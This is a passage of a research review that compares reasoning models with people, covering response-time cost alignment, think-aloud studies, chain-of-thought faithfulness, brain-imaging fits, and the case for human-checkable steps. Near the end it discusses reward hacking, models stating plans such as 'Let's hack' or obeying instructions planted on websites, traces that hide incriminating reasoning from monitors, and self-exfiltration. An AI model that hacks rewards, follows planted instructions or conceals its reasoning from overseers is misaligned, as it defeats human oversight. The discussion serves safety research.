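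How far a match should change someone's mind depends on how likely it would have been without a shared mechanism. In terms of odds,

$$\frac{P(\text{same} \mid \text{match})}{P(\text{different} \mid \text{match})} = \frac{P(\text{match} \mid \text{same})}{P(\text{match} \mid \text{different})} \times \frac{P(\text{same})}{P(\text{different})}$$

Almost any procedure takes longer on a sum with more numbers in it, so the first ratio on the right is close to 1 for a match of that kind, and the odds barely change. A match is stronger evidence when rival procedures would have produced a different result. Psychologists who infer mental procedures from response times look for problems on which two candidate procedures should take different amounts of time. The same approach can reveal a difference between systems whose overall correlation is high.

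In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, Wang (2026, a different Wang from Hu's co-author) did this with the data that de Varda and colleagues had released. On the grid puzzles, the models' traces were longer for puzzles that took people longer, but the correlations were only 0.16 to 0.30. Wang then compared successful and failed attempts at the same puzzle. People spent about 27% longer when they solved it than when they didn't, whereas the models' traces were about 26% longer on failed attempts. Failed traces also contained more hedging, such as "wait" and "hmm", than successful ones of the same length.

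Wang suggests that people often give up on a puzzle early if they don't expect to make progress, while models go on writing. People's recorded edits to the grid partly support this. They typically made 16 edits in the fastest quarter of failed attempts and 79 in the slowest, so some failures were brief and others involved a lot of work. People and models may also stop for different reasons. A person weighs the chance of a solution against their own time, whereas a model's tendency to continue depends on what its training rewarded.

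This evidence is limited because the data contain only one attempt by each model at each puzzle. They allow a comparison of different models on the same puzzle, but can't show what one model does when it succeeds and when it fails. The models also failed most of the puzzles (QwQ-32B got 380 of 400 wrong). The pattern was similar on the intuitive task, but the human result was not statistically significant. On relational reasoning, each model made only five to eight errors. Wang's separate analyses found that people and models both took longer when they succeeded, and only a joint analysis found a difference between them. Even so, the grid puzzles show that people and models can have a positive cost alignment and still have opposite habits about when to stop.

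### Changing the effort setting

Hu and Wang tested whether cost alignment depends on how much reasoning a model is asked to do. They ran gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b at low, medium and high effort on six of the seven tasks, leaving out the grid puzzles. Alignment might rise with effort, or it might peak at medium effort if the models reasoned too little at low effort and too much at high effort.

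Neither happened. The correlations within tasks were all positive, ranging from 0.24 to 0.91, and hardly changed with the setting. The correlation across tasks was 0.89 at all three levels. Hu and Wang conclude that training fixes how a model distributes its effort and that the setting only limits its total, hence the "ceiling" in their title.

However, the setting barely changed the length of the traces. For arithmetic, traces averaged about the same length at high effort as at low effort, and the changes on the other tasks were small compared with the differences between tasks. Hu and Wang had written that if the setting failed to alter trace length, finding no change in alignment would be uninformative. The models also always picked the most probable next token, so where the setting made little difference, the three conditions nearly repeated the same measurement. The statistical test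 was also inconclusive, favouring "no effect" by a little over 2 to 1, short of the 3 to 1 conventionally called moderate evidence.

The weak setting is also a problem for Vankov and colleagues, who used it on one of the same models. If it hardly changed how much the model wrote, their flat accuracy scores don't show that extra tokens are useless. The setting isn't always so weak. In the button game, Guiomar and colleagues describe a round in which the evidence shifted from favoring button C to favoring button A. At high effort gpt-oss-20b switched buttons, but at low effort it stayed with C.

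Hu and Wang's results for arithmetic are more useful. They compared easier and harder sums that differed in one respect, such as having two numbers or three. The models wrote more for the harder version in 47 of 48 comparisons, but this total counts each comparison at three near-identical effort settings, so 16 is a fairer count. Most of the comparisons also can't distinguish between procedures, since adding three numbers takes more work than adding two by almost any method.

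Carrying is the exception. 27 + 15 needs a carry and 21 + 15 doesn't, though both have the same number of digits. People took significantly longer over sums with a carry when the numbers were written in digits, but not when they were written in words. The larger model's traces were also significantly longer for sums with a carry when the numbers were in digits. The table-lookup program above would not have produced this difference, because it counts only digits. This is modest evidence that something in the model's procedure is sensitive to carrying. However, the smaller model didn't show the effect clearly, and a learned habit of writing more whenever a carry appears could also produce longer traces.

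### What happens to effort when a model copies traces

Distillation trains a student model to copy traces of the right form, so it is a good test of whether copying the wording also produces likeness in effort. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compares DeepSeek-R1 with six students trained on its traces, and with the ordinary Qwen and Llama models that most closely correspond to those students before distillation. The first phrase in the title refers to someone who tries to imitate how people walk in the city of Handan, fails, and forgets how to walk normally.

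On the same six tasks, the mean correlation with human times was 0.64 for R1, 0.53 for the base models prompted with "Let's think step by step", and 0.34 for the students. Copying R1's traces therefore made the students' effort less like people's, even though their average accuracy was higher than the base models' (90.0% compared with 85.7%).

Hu and colleagues explain the loss by what they call the Linear Inflation Law. On this account the students learned that reasoning should be long, and they stretch their base model's output by a constant factor of about 2.44 whatever the problem. But a constant factor can't lower the correlation, because

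$$\log(2.44 \times C_i) = \log 2.44 + \log C_i$$

and adding the same number to every value leaves a correlation as it was. If the students had simply written 2.44 times as much on every problem, they would have scored 0.53 like their base models.

The loss must instead come from how length varies between problems, which the factor of 2.44 doesn't measure. Hu and colleagues obtained that factor by dividing each model's average token count by its accuracy and fitting a line through the results. Suppose a base model writes 100, 200 and 400 tokens on three problems that take people 10, 20 and 40 seconds. Its cost alignment is 1, and so is that of a student that writes 244, 488 and 976 tokens. If the student instead writes 488, 976 and 244 tokens, its average length is the same, and so is the factor of 2.44 if accuracy is unchanged, but its cost alignment is −0.5.

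Other figures in the study fit this reading. Hu and colleagues also compared the models problem by problem, after removing the differences between tasks. The students' pattern of lengths correlated with people's at 0.21, down from 0.38 for the base models. Their correlation with R1's pattern was also slightly lower than the base models' (0.32 compared with 0.39), though that difference could be due to chance. The students had learned roughly how much R1 writes, but not which problems it writes more on.

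The study's own figures cast doubt on its further claim that human-like effort emerges from reinforcement learning. The base models are not reasoning models, and neither is DeepSeek-V3, which scored 0.56. Models that were only asked to write out their steps therefore showed most of the alignment that R1 shows. Reinforcement learning may have added something, but it is hard to say how much with only one teacher in the comparison.

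### Stories and invented words

Two studies from autumn 2026 extend the comparison to new kinds of problem, with opposite results. Arthur used abductive reasoning, which means choosing the best explanation for some observations. In one item, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and "they had to make it seem like part of the act". Participants had to decide whether this was because Alec had jumped up in front of everyone or because his phone had rung during a performance. Arthur chose this task because the form of a problem doesn't show how hard it is. Some forms of syllogism, by contrast, are known to be hard, so a model could learn to write more whenever one appears.

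Arthur collected response times from 120 people on 160 such items and compared them with trace lengths from seven reasoning models. Longer items took people longer to read (length and response time correlated at 0.67), so he removed the effect of length before calculating cost alignment. The remaining correlations ranged from 0.23 to 0.55. DeepSeek-V3's correlation was 0.20, which was not statistically significantly different from R1's 0.33. As in the distillation study, training a model to reason seems to have added less to the alignment than the headline figures suggest.

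The models also tended to fail where people did. People were right 82.5% of the time on items that R1 got right, and 47.8% of the time on items it got wrong. Arthur takes this as evidence that the models reason about the stories and haven't memorized the answers. The pattern could also arise because some of the official answers are debatable. The 47.8% is close to the 50% expected from guessing between two options, but people would also split about evenly on a story with two good explanations.

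Arthur's most useful finding for future studies is that averaging repeated runs can raise a model's correlation. Most of the results above come from running each model once per problem, always taking the most probable token. When he instead let gpt-oss-20b choose tokens with some randomness, ran it 25 times and averaged the lengths, its correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.55. A single trace may be unusually long for reasons unrelated to the problem, just as one participant may be slow because they were distracted. Earlier studies may therefore have underestimated cost alignment. Noise could also explain part of the students' low scores in the distillation study, if their traces were more erratic than those of their base models. Repeated runs would show whether it does.

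Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudowords as probes*, found no such agreement for invented words. In one experiment, Italian speakers saw a real word such as *alcolismo* (alcoholism) and chose which of two made-up words, *enfi* or *mavinchi*, was closer to it in meaning. In the other, they matched a made-up word to one of two real ones. Chen and colleagues recorded how many reasoning tokens R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini used on the same items, with two versions of the instructions. Seven of the eight resulting correlations with human response times were not significant. The eighth, 0.28 for o4-mini, was barely significant, and one such result in eight tests could easily be chance.

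Each experiment had only 50 items, so a weak relation like the 0.27 for relational reasoning could have gone undetected. A relation as strong as de Varda and colleagues' average of 0.57 is much less likely, since that value lies outside the 95% confidence intervals of all eight correlations.

Unlike the other tasks, the invented words had no answer that anyone could work out. People often disagreed about them, and any agreement depended on the sound and spelling of parts of the words. Chen and colleagues suggest that language models may miss these cues because they receive text as tokens. GPT-4o's tokenizer, for example, splits the invented word *mesetta* into *mes* and *etta*, which preserves a real Italian suffix, but it cuts *silargloipe* into four pieces, none of which has a recognizable meaning in Italian. If they are right, the items that make a person hesitate may contain nothing that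 would lead the model to generate more tokens.

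## Measuring likeness in written steps and internal activity

To compare a model's written steps with a person's, researchers need a record of the person's steps. They usually rely on what people say or write about their own thinking. The quality of these accounts depends on when people give them and what the researcher asks.

### Thinking aloud

In a think-aloud study, participants say whatever comes to mind while they solve a problem, and researchers study the transcript. The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon defended the method in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980). They reasoned that people keep a few things in mind at any moment and can report those directly. Saying aloud what they are already saying silently takes almost no extra effort. Putting a mental image into words takes longer but shouldn't change the order of their thoughts. But participants who have to justify every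 step must look for reasons that would not otherwise have come up, and the search can change how they solve the problem.

Ericsson and Simon therefore considered such reports valid only if participants spoke during the task or immediately after it, before they forgot, and if the researcher asked what they were thinking, not why. Even then, the report leaves out whatever the person did without attending to it. For example, someone multiplying 17 by 24 can say "four sevens are twenty-eight, carry two", but can't say how they retrieved the 28.

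Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, tested whether thinking aloud changes how people reason. Participants played the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by basic arithmetic to make 24. On the same problems, the 640 people asked to think aloud succeeded 49% of the time, and the 60 given no such instruction succeeded 53% of the time, a difference just short of statistical significance. Thinking aloud also took longer, averaging 125 seconds compared with 118. But the same problems were slow in both groups (the average times correlated at 0.95), and an earlier meta-analysis of 94 studies found no evidence that thinking aloud changes behaviour. The spoken record does have gaps, and Wurgaft and colleagues discarded 1,240 of 6,400 attempts because the transcript contained nothing relevant, even though their software prompted people who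 went quiet.

Some evidence also suggests that these transcripts reveal things that behaviour alone doesn't. In *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) used data from 72 people who thought aloud while choosing between gambles. A language model wrote small programs to explain each person's choices, using either the choices alone or the choices and the transcript. Xie and colleagues then tested the programs on ten choices it hadn't seen. The programs written with transcripts fitted these choices better on average, and did so for 59.7% of participants. If the transcripts had nothing to do with how people chose, they shouldn't have helped.

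For 69.4% of participants, the transcript also led to a program with a different kind of mechanism. This is weaker evidence, because Xie and colleagues don't report how often two searches using the same data would produce different kinds of mechanism.

### Explaining a choice afterwards

People do much worse when asked why they did something. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which passers-by picked the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered. In another experiment, students memorized word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later had to name a detergent. Such pairs doubled the frequency of the related answer, here Tide, from 10% to 20%. When explaining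 their answers, the students rarely mentioned the word pairs. They said, for instance, that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mother used it.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments and explain them using everyday theories about what usually causes such judgments. In support, they showed that outsiders who had only read a description of the situation gave much the same explanations as the participants.

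Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) went further in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*. They showed 120 people pairs of face photographs and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants detected no more than 26% of the swaps, even counting those they mentioned only later. On the other swapped trials, they explained a choice they had not made, sometimes citing a feature that only the rejected face had. These explanations were as detailed, emotional and confident as those for real choices. The researchers named the effect choice blindness.

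Critics of Nisbett and Wilson replied that some of the experiments required participants to report something they could not know. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller (1978) pointed out that an effect may be visible only when a researcher compares groups, but each participant sees only one condition. For the stocking experiment, Nisbett and Wilson suggested that shoppers may hold off choosing until they have seen the last pair. A shopper who did this and then said that the last pair looked best might be giving a true but incomplete account.

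Ericsson and Simon replied that the experiments broke their conditions, because the researchers asked for reasons, asked afterwards, and often asked about things the participants had never attended to. Questioning people differently does help. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the photograph experiment, but for some choices an interviewer first guided participants through recalling how they had decided. Participants detected 80% of the swaps for those choices.

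### Reasons for other people

In *Why Do Humans Reason?*, Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber (2011) argue that reasoning evolved mainly for persuading others and judging their arguments. This would explain why people produce reasons so readily and check them so poorly. If the theory is right, we would expect people to favour their own side and settle for weak reasons until someone objects, but to be more demanding when they evaluate other people's reasons.

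David Moshman and Molly Geil (1998) gave students a logic puzzle in which they had to decide which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. Only 9% of students working alone solved it, compared with 75% of groups. Emmanuel Trouche, Mercier and colleagues (2016) used a method from choice blindness research. Participants wrote arguments for their answers to reasoning problems, then assessed what they thought were other people's arguments, one of which was their own. More than half of those who didn't notice rejected their own argument, and they were more likely to reject it if their answer had been wrong.

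In a commentary on Mercier and Sperber's paper, the psychologist Jonathan Evans objected that reasoning is also for thinking, for instance when someone works through an imagined situation alone. The success of groups also fits other theories, since a group needs only one member who finds the answer and can explain it. Even if the evolutionary claim is wrong, Trouche's participants still accepted arguments from themselves that they rejected when they came from others.

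A think-aloud transcript is therefore reasonable evidence of which partial results and options a person attended to, and in what order. An explanation written afterwards is evidence of what the writer thinks supports the answer and expects readers to accept. It may also describe how the writer reached the answer, especially if they needed to write out the steps, as in long multiplication on paper. Most explanations in a language model's training text, such as textbook solutions, were written afterwards for readers. A model can reproduce these explanations closely without its steps resembling the thinking the writers did beforehand.

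### Comparing traces with transcripts

Transcripts are hard to compare until someone converts them to a common form. Wurgaft and colleagues turned each one into a graph, with a point for each set of numbers still available and a line for each operation the player tried. Two of the researchers took over eight hours on average to convert 50 attempts. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, converted all 4,947 usable attempts in under two hours, though its graphs matched the researchers' graphs less closely than the researchers' graphs matched each other.

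The graphs show that people rarely worked backwards. Only 9% of attempts included a subgoal, and the most common kind was a pair of numbers that multiply to 24. People also tried more operations when they failed than when they succeeded. On the grid puzzles, people spent less time on failed attempts, but an attempt at the Game of 24 ended only with a correct answer or after three minutes. The game is also a popular test for language models, so researchers could convert the models' reasoning traces into the same kind of graph.

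Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026), in *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, directly compared GPT-4.1's output with 630 transcribed remarks by ten students working through chemistry problems with tutoring software. At each step, they asked the model to act as a novice and produce the next remark. They gave it either the student's previous remark alone or that remark along with the problem and the student's earlier work. The model wrote much more than the students did. When one student said only "Two atoms", it continued with a complete solution.

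Borchers and colleagues scored remarks for similarity of meaning, where 1 is the maximum. The model's remarks averaged only 0.16 to 0.19 against what the students said next. This result is hard to interpret by itself, because two students at the same step might say different things. The model differed more clearly from the students in how closely its remarks followed on from the previous one. It scored 0.22 higher than the students with little context and 0.44 higher with more, so extra information about the student made the imitation less realistic in this respect.

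The model also overestimated the students, who got about 36% of steps right. Its average prediction was 69% with little context and 83% with more, and its predictions barely distinguished students' correct steps from their incorrect ones. Borchers and colleagues suggest that the model learned from polished solutions by experts, and they note that it has no working-memory limit to interrupt it. They used a short prompt and no fine-tuning, so a model trained on real transcripts might do better. The study tested only how well a model imitates a student, so it gives little evidence about the trace a model writes when solving a problem for itself.

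*Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) draws on cognitive science for a taxonomy of 28 elements of reasoning. Some are standards that reasoning should meet, such as logical coherence. Others concern how a reasoner monitors its own progress, organizes what it knows, or transforms the problem, for example by breaking it into parts. Kargupta and colleagues looked for these elements in over 170,000 reasoning traces from 17 models and in 54 transcripts of people thinking aloud. People more often nested one line of thought inside another and monitored their own progress, while models tended to move forward one step at a time. The difference was greatest on loosely defined problems.

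They also gave models an outline of the structure that successful traces had used, which improved performance by up to 60% on complex problems. This suggests that the models could already produce these elements but often didn't. However, the labels are based on how a passage reads, so "let me check this" can count as monitoring even if the model checked nothing.

### The Alignment Score

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought as a Lens*, reduce the comparison to a single number. For every pair of steps in a trace, a separate language model estimates the probabilities that one step implies the other, contradicts it, or does neither. The entropy of these three probabilities,

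$$H_{ij} = -\sum_{k} p_k \log_2 p_k$$

is 0 when the classifier is certain and about 1.58 when it finds all three equally likely. Wang and colleagues calculate these values for the model's trace and for a reference solution, and divide each set by its total so that it sums to 1. If the results are $q$ for the trace and $r$ for the reference, and $m$ is their average, then

$$\text{Alignment Score} = 100 \times \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(r \,\|\, m) - \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(q \,\|\, m)\right)$$

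where KL is a standard measure of how far one distribution differs from another. Identical patterns score 100.

This formula compares the trace's pattern of uncertainty with the reference's, without comparing their steps directly. Entropy is the same whichever label the classifier is certain of, so a trace whose steps contradict one another could match a reference whose steps support one another. Dividing by the total also removes the overall level of uncertainty. If the reference has entropies of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 and the trace has 0.4, 1.2 and 0.4, the score is 100, although the classifier was twice as uncertain about the trace.

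The formula also doesn't match some of the published scores. Traces with one step and a conclusion have only one pair, so after division both sets contain just the number 1 and the score should be 100. Wang and colleagues report averages of 75 to 82 for such traces, so their calculation must have differed from the formula.

Across eight models, the average score correlated at 0.83 to 0.88 with results on three standard benchmarks, so it is a rough guide to which models are stronger. But the score changes little over a wide range of ability. On questions with three-step references, Falcon-7B scored 73.4 with 23% of its answers correct, about the rate expected from guessing, while GPT-4o scored 78.8 with 93% correct. Wang and colleagues generated several traces per question and selected the one with the highest score, which raised the score by 8 points and accuracy by 0.6 points compared with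 a majority vote.

Language models wrote the reference solutions that Wang and colleagues describe as "human-preferred". Three models produced over 15,000 candidates, and the researchers discarded those with wrong answers. Another model then rated the rest for readability and coherence, which left about 2,000. The researchers checked these for quality and kept 1,024, without collecting anyone else's preferences. The prompt also told each tested model to copy an example's style and number of steps. A high Alignment Score can therefore show that a trace has a pattern similar to that of a tidy, model-written solution, but not that the trace resembles human thinking or is faithful. Wang and colleagues also warn against taking the score as a guarantee of truth or accuracy.

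### Whether the steps produce the answer

In sound reasoning the steps determine the answer, but another solver can write the same steps without using them to reach the answer. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested for this difference in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* In their ideal causal chain, the instructions lead to the steps and only the steps lead to the answer. They corrupted the steps and left the instructions alone to see whether the steps matter. They also kept the steps fixed and either reworded the instructions or added a hint towards a wrong answer, to see whether the instructions affect the answer directly.

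GPT-3.5 behaved in opposite ways on two kinds of arithmetic:

| GPT-3.5's accuracy | Word problems | Adding long numbers |
|---|---|---|
| With its own steps | 74.2% | 78.2% |
| With random digits put into the steps | 1.8% | 76.4% |
| With its own steps and a hint towards a wrong answer | 74.6% | 22.8% |

On word problems, the model's answers depended on its written steps and not on the hint, as the ideal requires, but on addition they depended on the hint and hardly at all on the steps. Consistent with this, more than 60% of its incorrect workings for addition still ended in the right answer.

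Bao and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Llama 2 models on six tasks, for 24 combinations of model and task. Only 4 showed the ideal chain, in which the steps alone affected the answer. In 10, both the steps and the instructions affected the answer, and in 5 only the instructions did. In the remaining 5, neither had a detectable effect. GPT-4 was much more accurate than GPT-3.5 but showed the ideal chain no more often.

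The classification is less firm than these totals suggest, because "no effect" means only that a statistical test didn't find one. On a task with 204 questions, the hint lowered GPT-3.5's score by 2.5 percentage points, which wasn't significant, so that combination counts as an ideal chain. On another task with 600 questions, a smaller drop of 1.7 points was significant, so that combination doesn't count as one.

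Bao and colleagues also tested no people. They took the ideal chain from earlier research on how rational people solve complex problems, so their result of 4 out of 24 compares models with that ideal. Choice blindness suggests that people would often fall short of it too, at least when they explain their preferences. For a fair comparison, researchers would need to alter a line of a person's working and check whether the answer changed. The models tested date from 2023, before reasoning models, so newer models may give different proportions.

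In a small Mistral model, the average effect of the written steps on the answer was 0.20 after pretraining, 0.18 after fine-tuning on instructions, and 0.14 after training on human preferences. In this one family of models, the later stages evidently didn't make the answers depend more on the steps.

### Predicting brain activity

A comparison of internal activity doesn't depend on what either side writes. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen in thousands of small volumes of the brain, called voxels, as a slow and indirect sign of neural activity. Researchers scan people while they work on a set of problems, give a model the same problems as text, and record its activations. Using most of the problems, they fit a formula for each voxel,

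$$\hat{y} = Wx + b$$

where $x$ is the model's activations, $\hat{y}$ is the predicted brain response, and $W$ and $b$ are the fitted numbers. They then predict the responses to the remaining problems and correlate the predictions with the scans. Scans are noisy, so researchers often divide this correlation by a ceiling, which they estimate from how well people's scans predict one another.

Xiao, Du and Lin (2026), in *Beyond representational alignment with brain-guided language models for robust reasoning*, compared ten language models with brain scans of ten people judging 70 deductive arguments. The arguments were about invented things, with statements such as "All blons are pink". Some were syllogisms and others were comparisons (such as Ned being slower than Max). In brain regions associated with deduction, the models reached about 76% of the ceiling on average. When Xiao and colleagues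 analysed each type of argument separately, the figure fell to about 27%.

The ceiling for all the arguments was only 0.257, so 76% of it is a correlation of about 0.20. The percentages are ratios of one correlation to another, although Xiao and colleagues call them shares of explainable variance. Squaring the ratios gives shares of variance of roughly 58% and 7%.

As with cost alignment across tasks, much of the higher figure probably comes from differences between the types of problem, since people's brains respond differently to syllogisms and comparisons. Within each type, the models still scored well above untrained networks, so part of their match with the scans came from what they had learned.

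Language models learned from text, while logical reasoning in people seems not to rely on the brain's language network. PsyPost's *Neuroscientists reveal that logical reasoning does not require language* describes a study that mapped this network in 29 adults and scanned them during logic tasks.

Xiao and colleagues also used the scans to change the models. When a model answered wrongly, they shifted its activations to make the predicted brain response more like that of a person who had answered correctly. In six models, this corrected every error. The procedure checked the answer repeatedly and stopped once it was right, which makes success easier on true-or-false questions. However, random signals did significantly worse under the same rules. Adding brain data to ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy by 2.2% on average.

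These gains show that the scans contain information a model can use, but not that the information comes from the person's reasoning. The participants answered by pressing one of two buttons, and the regions included the precentral gyrus, which controls movement, so the scans may partly encode the correct answer. However, Xiao and colleagues found that real scans worked better as training targets than the answer labels did.

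### Learning a game in the scanner

*Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used a more complicated task. In the scanner, 32 people learned simple video games whose rules they had to discover. Reasoning models received text descriptions of the screens each person had seen, and the researchers recorded the models' activations before the models wrote anything. Predictions from the strongest models correlated with activity in visual areas at about 0.07 to 0.10. The best agent trained on the games by conventional reinforcement learning stayed below 0.015, and untrained versions of the language models also did much worse.

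Botos and colleagues then tested what the predictions depended on. Cutting the history of the game to a tenth of its length and adding hints about how such games work both hardly affected the predictions. They conclude that the match concerns how the models represent the current state of the game, not how they plan or learn. This is to be expected, since the models watched each moment without choosing a move.

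Qwen3.5-35B-A3B best predicted brain activity, but DeepSeek V4-Pro played most like people, measured by how many moves it needed to win a level for the first time. After that first win, people typically needed 32 moves to win again. The models typically needed between 45 and 88, depending on the model, mainly because some repeated their first winning route, including its detours.

A small experiment in *Brain alignment of reasoning and action representations from vision-language and action models* (2026) did include a trace. Activations at the end of Qwen3.5's trace correlated with players' brain activity at only 0.012, compared with 0.031 for its final answer. Other models reached about 0.047 from the prompt alone. The result is preliminary and could be due to the length of the traces or where the researchers measured the activations. But it doesn't support the idea that a model is most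 like a brain while writing out its reasoning.

### What a good prediction leaves open

Researchers can also compare brains and models without predicting individual voxels, for example by testing whether problems that produce similar brain activity also produce similar model activations. *Large Language Models Show Signs of Alignment with Human Neurocognition* (2025) did this for eight models on a pattern-completion task and found correlations of about 0.17 to 0.25.

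Another way to measure likeness is to compare how brains and models divide up tasks. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) covers 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning, four domains that rely on different networks in the human brain. The researchers used pairs of nearly identical prompts with different correct answers to estimate how much each artificial neuron contributed to the answer. Tasks that share a brain network in people used substantially overlapping sets of neurons in the models, and tasks from different networks used largely separate ones. Because the method estimates each neuron's contribution, it gives more direct evidence about mechanism than a correlation does, but a model that divides tasks as the brain does could still solve them differently.

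Predicting brain scans from a model's activations has the same limit. The fitted formula can draw on information anywhere in the activations, regardless of whether or how the model uses it. If two game-playing models both represent where the enemies are on the screen, either one's activations could predict the scans, even though one model might plan ten moves ahead while the other runs from whatever is nearest.

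*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) applies this criticism to the claim that fine-tuning on human choices made Centaur's activations more like brain activity. It reports high correlations for several kinds of model, even under comparatively weak conditions, and concludes that such correlations are poor evidence of a shared process. It also argues against inferring a mental process from activity in a brain region, because many of the regions in question deal with vision, movement or other general task demands.

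How closely a model's internal activity matches brain activity can still affect what the model is able to do. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026), researchers trained a model to predict brain activity badly. Across more than 200 datasets, its language skills were significantly weaker than those of a control model trained to preserve the match, especially in grammar and meaning. Some of what a model shares with the brain therefore appears to be useful for language. To show that a model and a person reason by the same procedure, researchers would need a different experiment. They would disrupt a particular intermediate result in the model and check whether it then makes the same errors as a person who has lost track of that result.

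## Whether human reasoning is a sound target

A developer who wants a model to reason like a person could be aiming for human values (pursuing what people care about), human-checkable steps (writing a trace that a person could test line by line) or a human psychological process (working through a problem internally as a person does). Having one of these doesn't guarantee the others. Anyone who remembers some algebra can check the multiplication of 17 by 24 as a difference of two squares, though few people would multiply that way. Similarly, a swindler has a human psychological process but lacks the values that most people would want in a model.

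The case for human-like reasoning draws on three premises:

1. People can check reasoning that proceeds in human steps.
2. A system with human concepts will extend human values to new cases as people would.
3. People work better with a system whose mistakes they can anticipate.

### Premise 1: people can check human steps

Outcome supervision grades only a model's final answer, while process supervision grades each step. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI compared the two. In one of their sample problems, the model had to find the numerator of a fraction that equals 2/5 and whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times the numerator. The model wrote x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 and then 5x = 6x − 14, which gives the correct answer, 14. If it had written 5x = 6x − 7, it would have answered 7. A grader could tell from that answer that the model had made a mistake,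 but would need to see the steps to find it.

People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 model-written solutions as positive, negative or neutral. Lightman and colleagues used these labels to train a reward model, which is a model that scores another model's output. It estimates the probability $p_t$ that each step is correct and multiplies the results:

$$\text{score} = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_T$$

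If four steps score 0.98 each and a fifth scores 0.3, the solution's score is their product, about 0.28, so a single doubtful step can give the whole solution a low score.

For each test problem, the researchers generated many solutions and kept the one the reward model scored highest. With a reward model trained on graded steps, the chosen solution was right for 78.2% of a set of 500 hard mathematics problems. On recent science and mathematics exams, it was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers. The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller comparison on identical ones, in which the large reward model did the grading instead of people. Training on graded steps again gave better results.

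The study is good evidence that checking steps helps find right answers, but the steps didn't have to be human-like. The graders judged whether a step was correct and reasonable, not whether they would have taken it themselves, so the difference of two squares would have passed. Lightman and colleagues also didn't use the scores to train the model that wrote the solutions, so their results can't show what a model would write if its reward depended on those scores.

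DeepSeek gave up on grading steps when it developed R1. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the company found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and hard to judge whether one was correct. It also concluded that using a model as the judge leads to reward hacking, in which the trained model finds outputs that score well without being good. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reports that rewards for steps give more frequent feedback but are harder to collect, and easier to hack if the developer specifies them badly.

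Developers can avoid the cost of human graders by scoring reasoning steps automatically. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes one method, Math-Shepherd, in which a model continues from a given step several times. The step's score is the share of continuations that reach the known answer. This rewards steps that tend to lead to that answer, whether or not a person could follow them, so process supervision doesn't always favour steps that people can check.

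The case for oversight doesn't depend on grading steps in training. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends having an automated monitor read a model's trace and flag signs of misbehaviour. The position paper, by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, gives two reasons why this could work.

A model can do only so much work in a single pass, so it must write out any long enough series of dependent steps in its reasoning trace. Korbak and colleagues, like Levy and colleagues, expect pretraining to keep the words in the trace close to their ordinary meanings, so that people can understand them by default.

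The other is propensity, meaning that models often write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. When models have exploited flaws in their reward or obeyed instructions planted on a website, they have often stated the plan in their traces, in phrases such as "Let's hack".

The most serious objection is that a trace can omit the part of the reasoning an overseer needs to see. Korbak and colleagues concede that, even on a hard task, the written reasoning might look harmless while the incriminating part stays in the activations, and that some dangerous actions may take little reasoning at all. A clean trace is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe. They reply that a monitor that catches only some misbehaviour can still be useful as one safeguard among several. They also think that many of the worst harms, such as a model copying itself out of its developer's control, would probably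 require extended planning, though they call this an open question.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) suggests studying whether AI monitors can interpret reasoning traces that people find unintelligible. If they can, human-checkable steps would matter less for catching misbehaviour. But people would then have to rely on the monitor's interpretation, which they could not check against the text.

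Monitoring and process supervision can also conflict. Korbak and colleagues think traces are informative partly because training on final answers puts little direct pressure on how they look. Process supervision adds such pressure and could make traces less faithful. Traces could also become less useful for monitoring if much longer reinforcement learning made their wording drift away from readable English, or if new architectures reasoned without writing anything. Still, Korbak and colleagues say developers might reasonably accept process supervision that greatly improved a model's behaviour and made it only slightly harder to monitor. They recommend that developers measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding which models to train and release.

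All of this supports having models reason in steps that people can check. It is relevant to human values only indirectly, in that overseers who can read a model's plans are more likely to notice bad aims. It gives no reason to want the model's psychological process to be human, since a monitor reads what the model wrote.

### Premise 2: human concepts carry human values to new cases

Suppose a hospital trains a system to keep patients' information private, using examples that all involve names and diagnoses. A caller then asks how often a neighbour's car has been parked outside the cancer clinic. Most people would see that the answer could reveal a diagnosis. A system that had learned to protect only names and diagnoses would have passed every test in training, but it would answer the caller.

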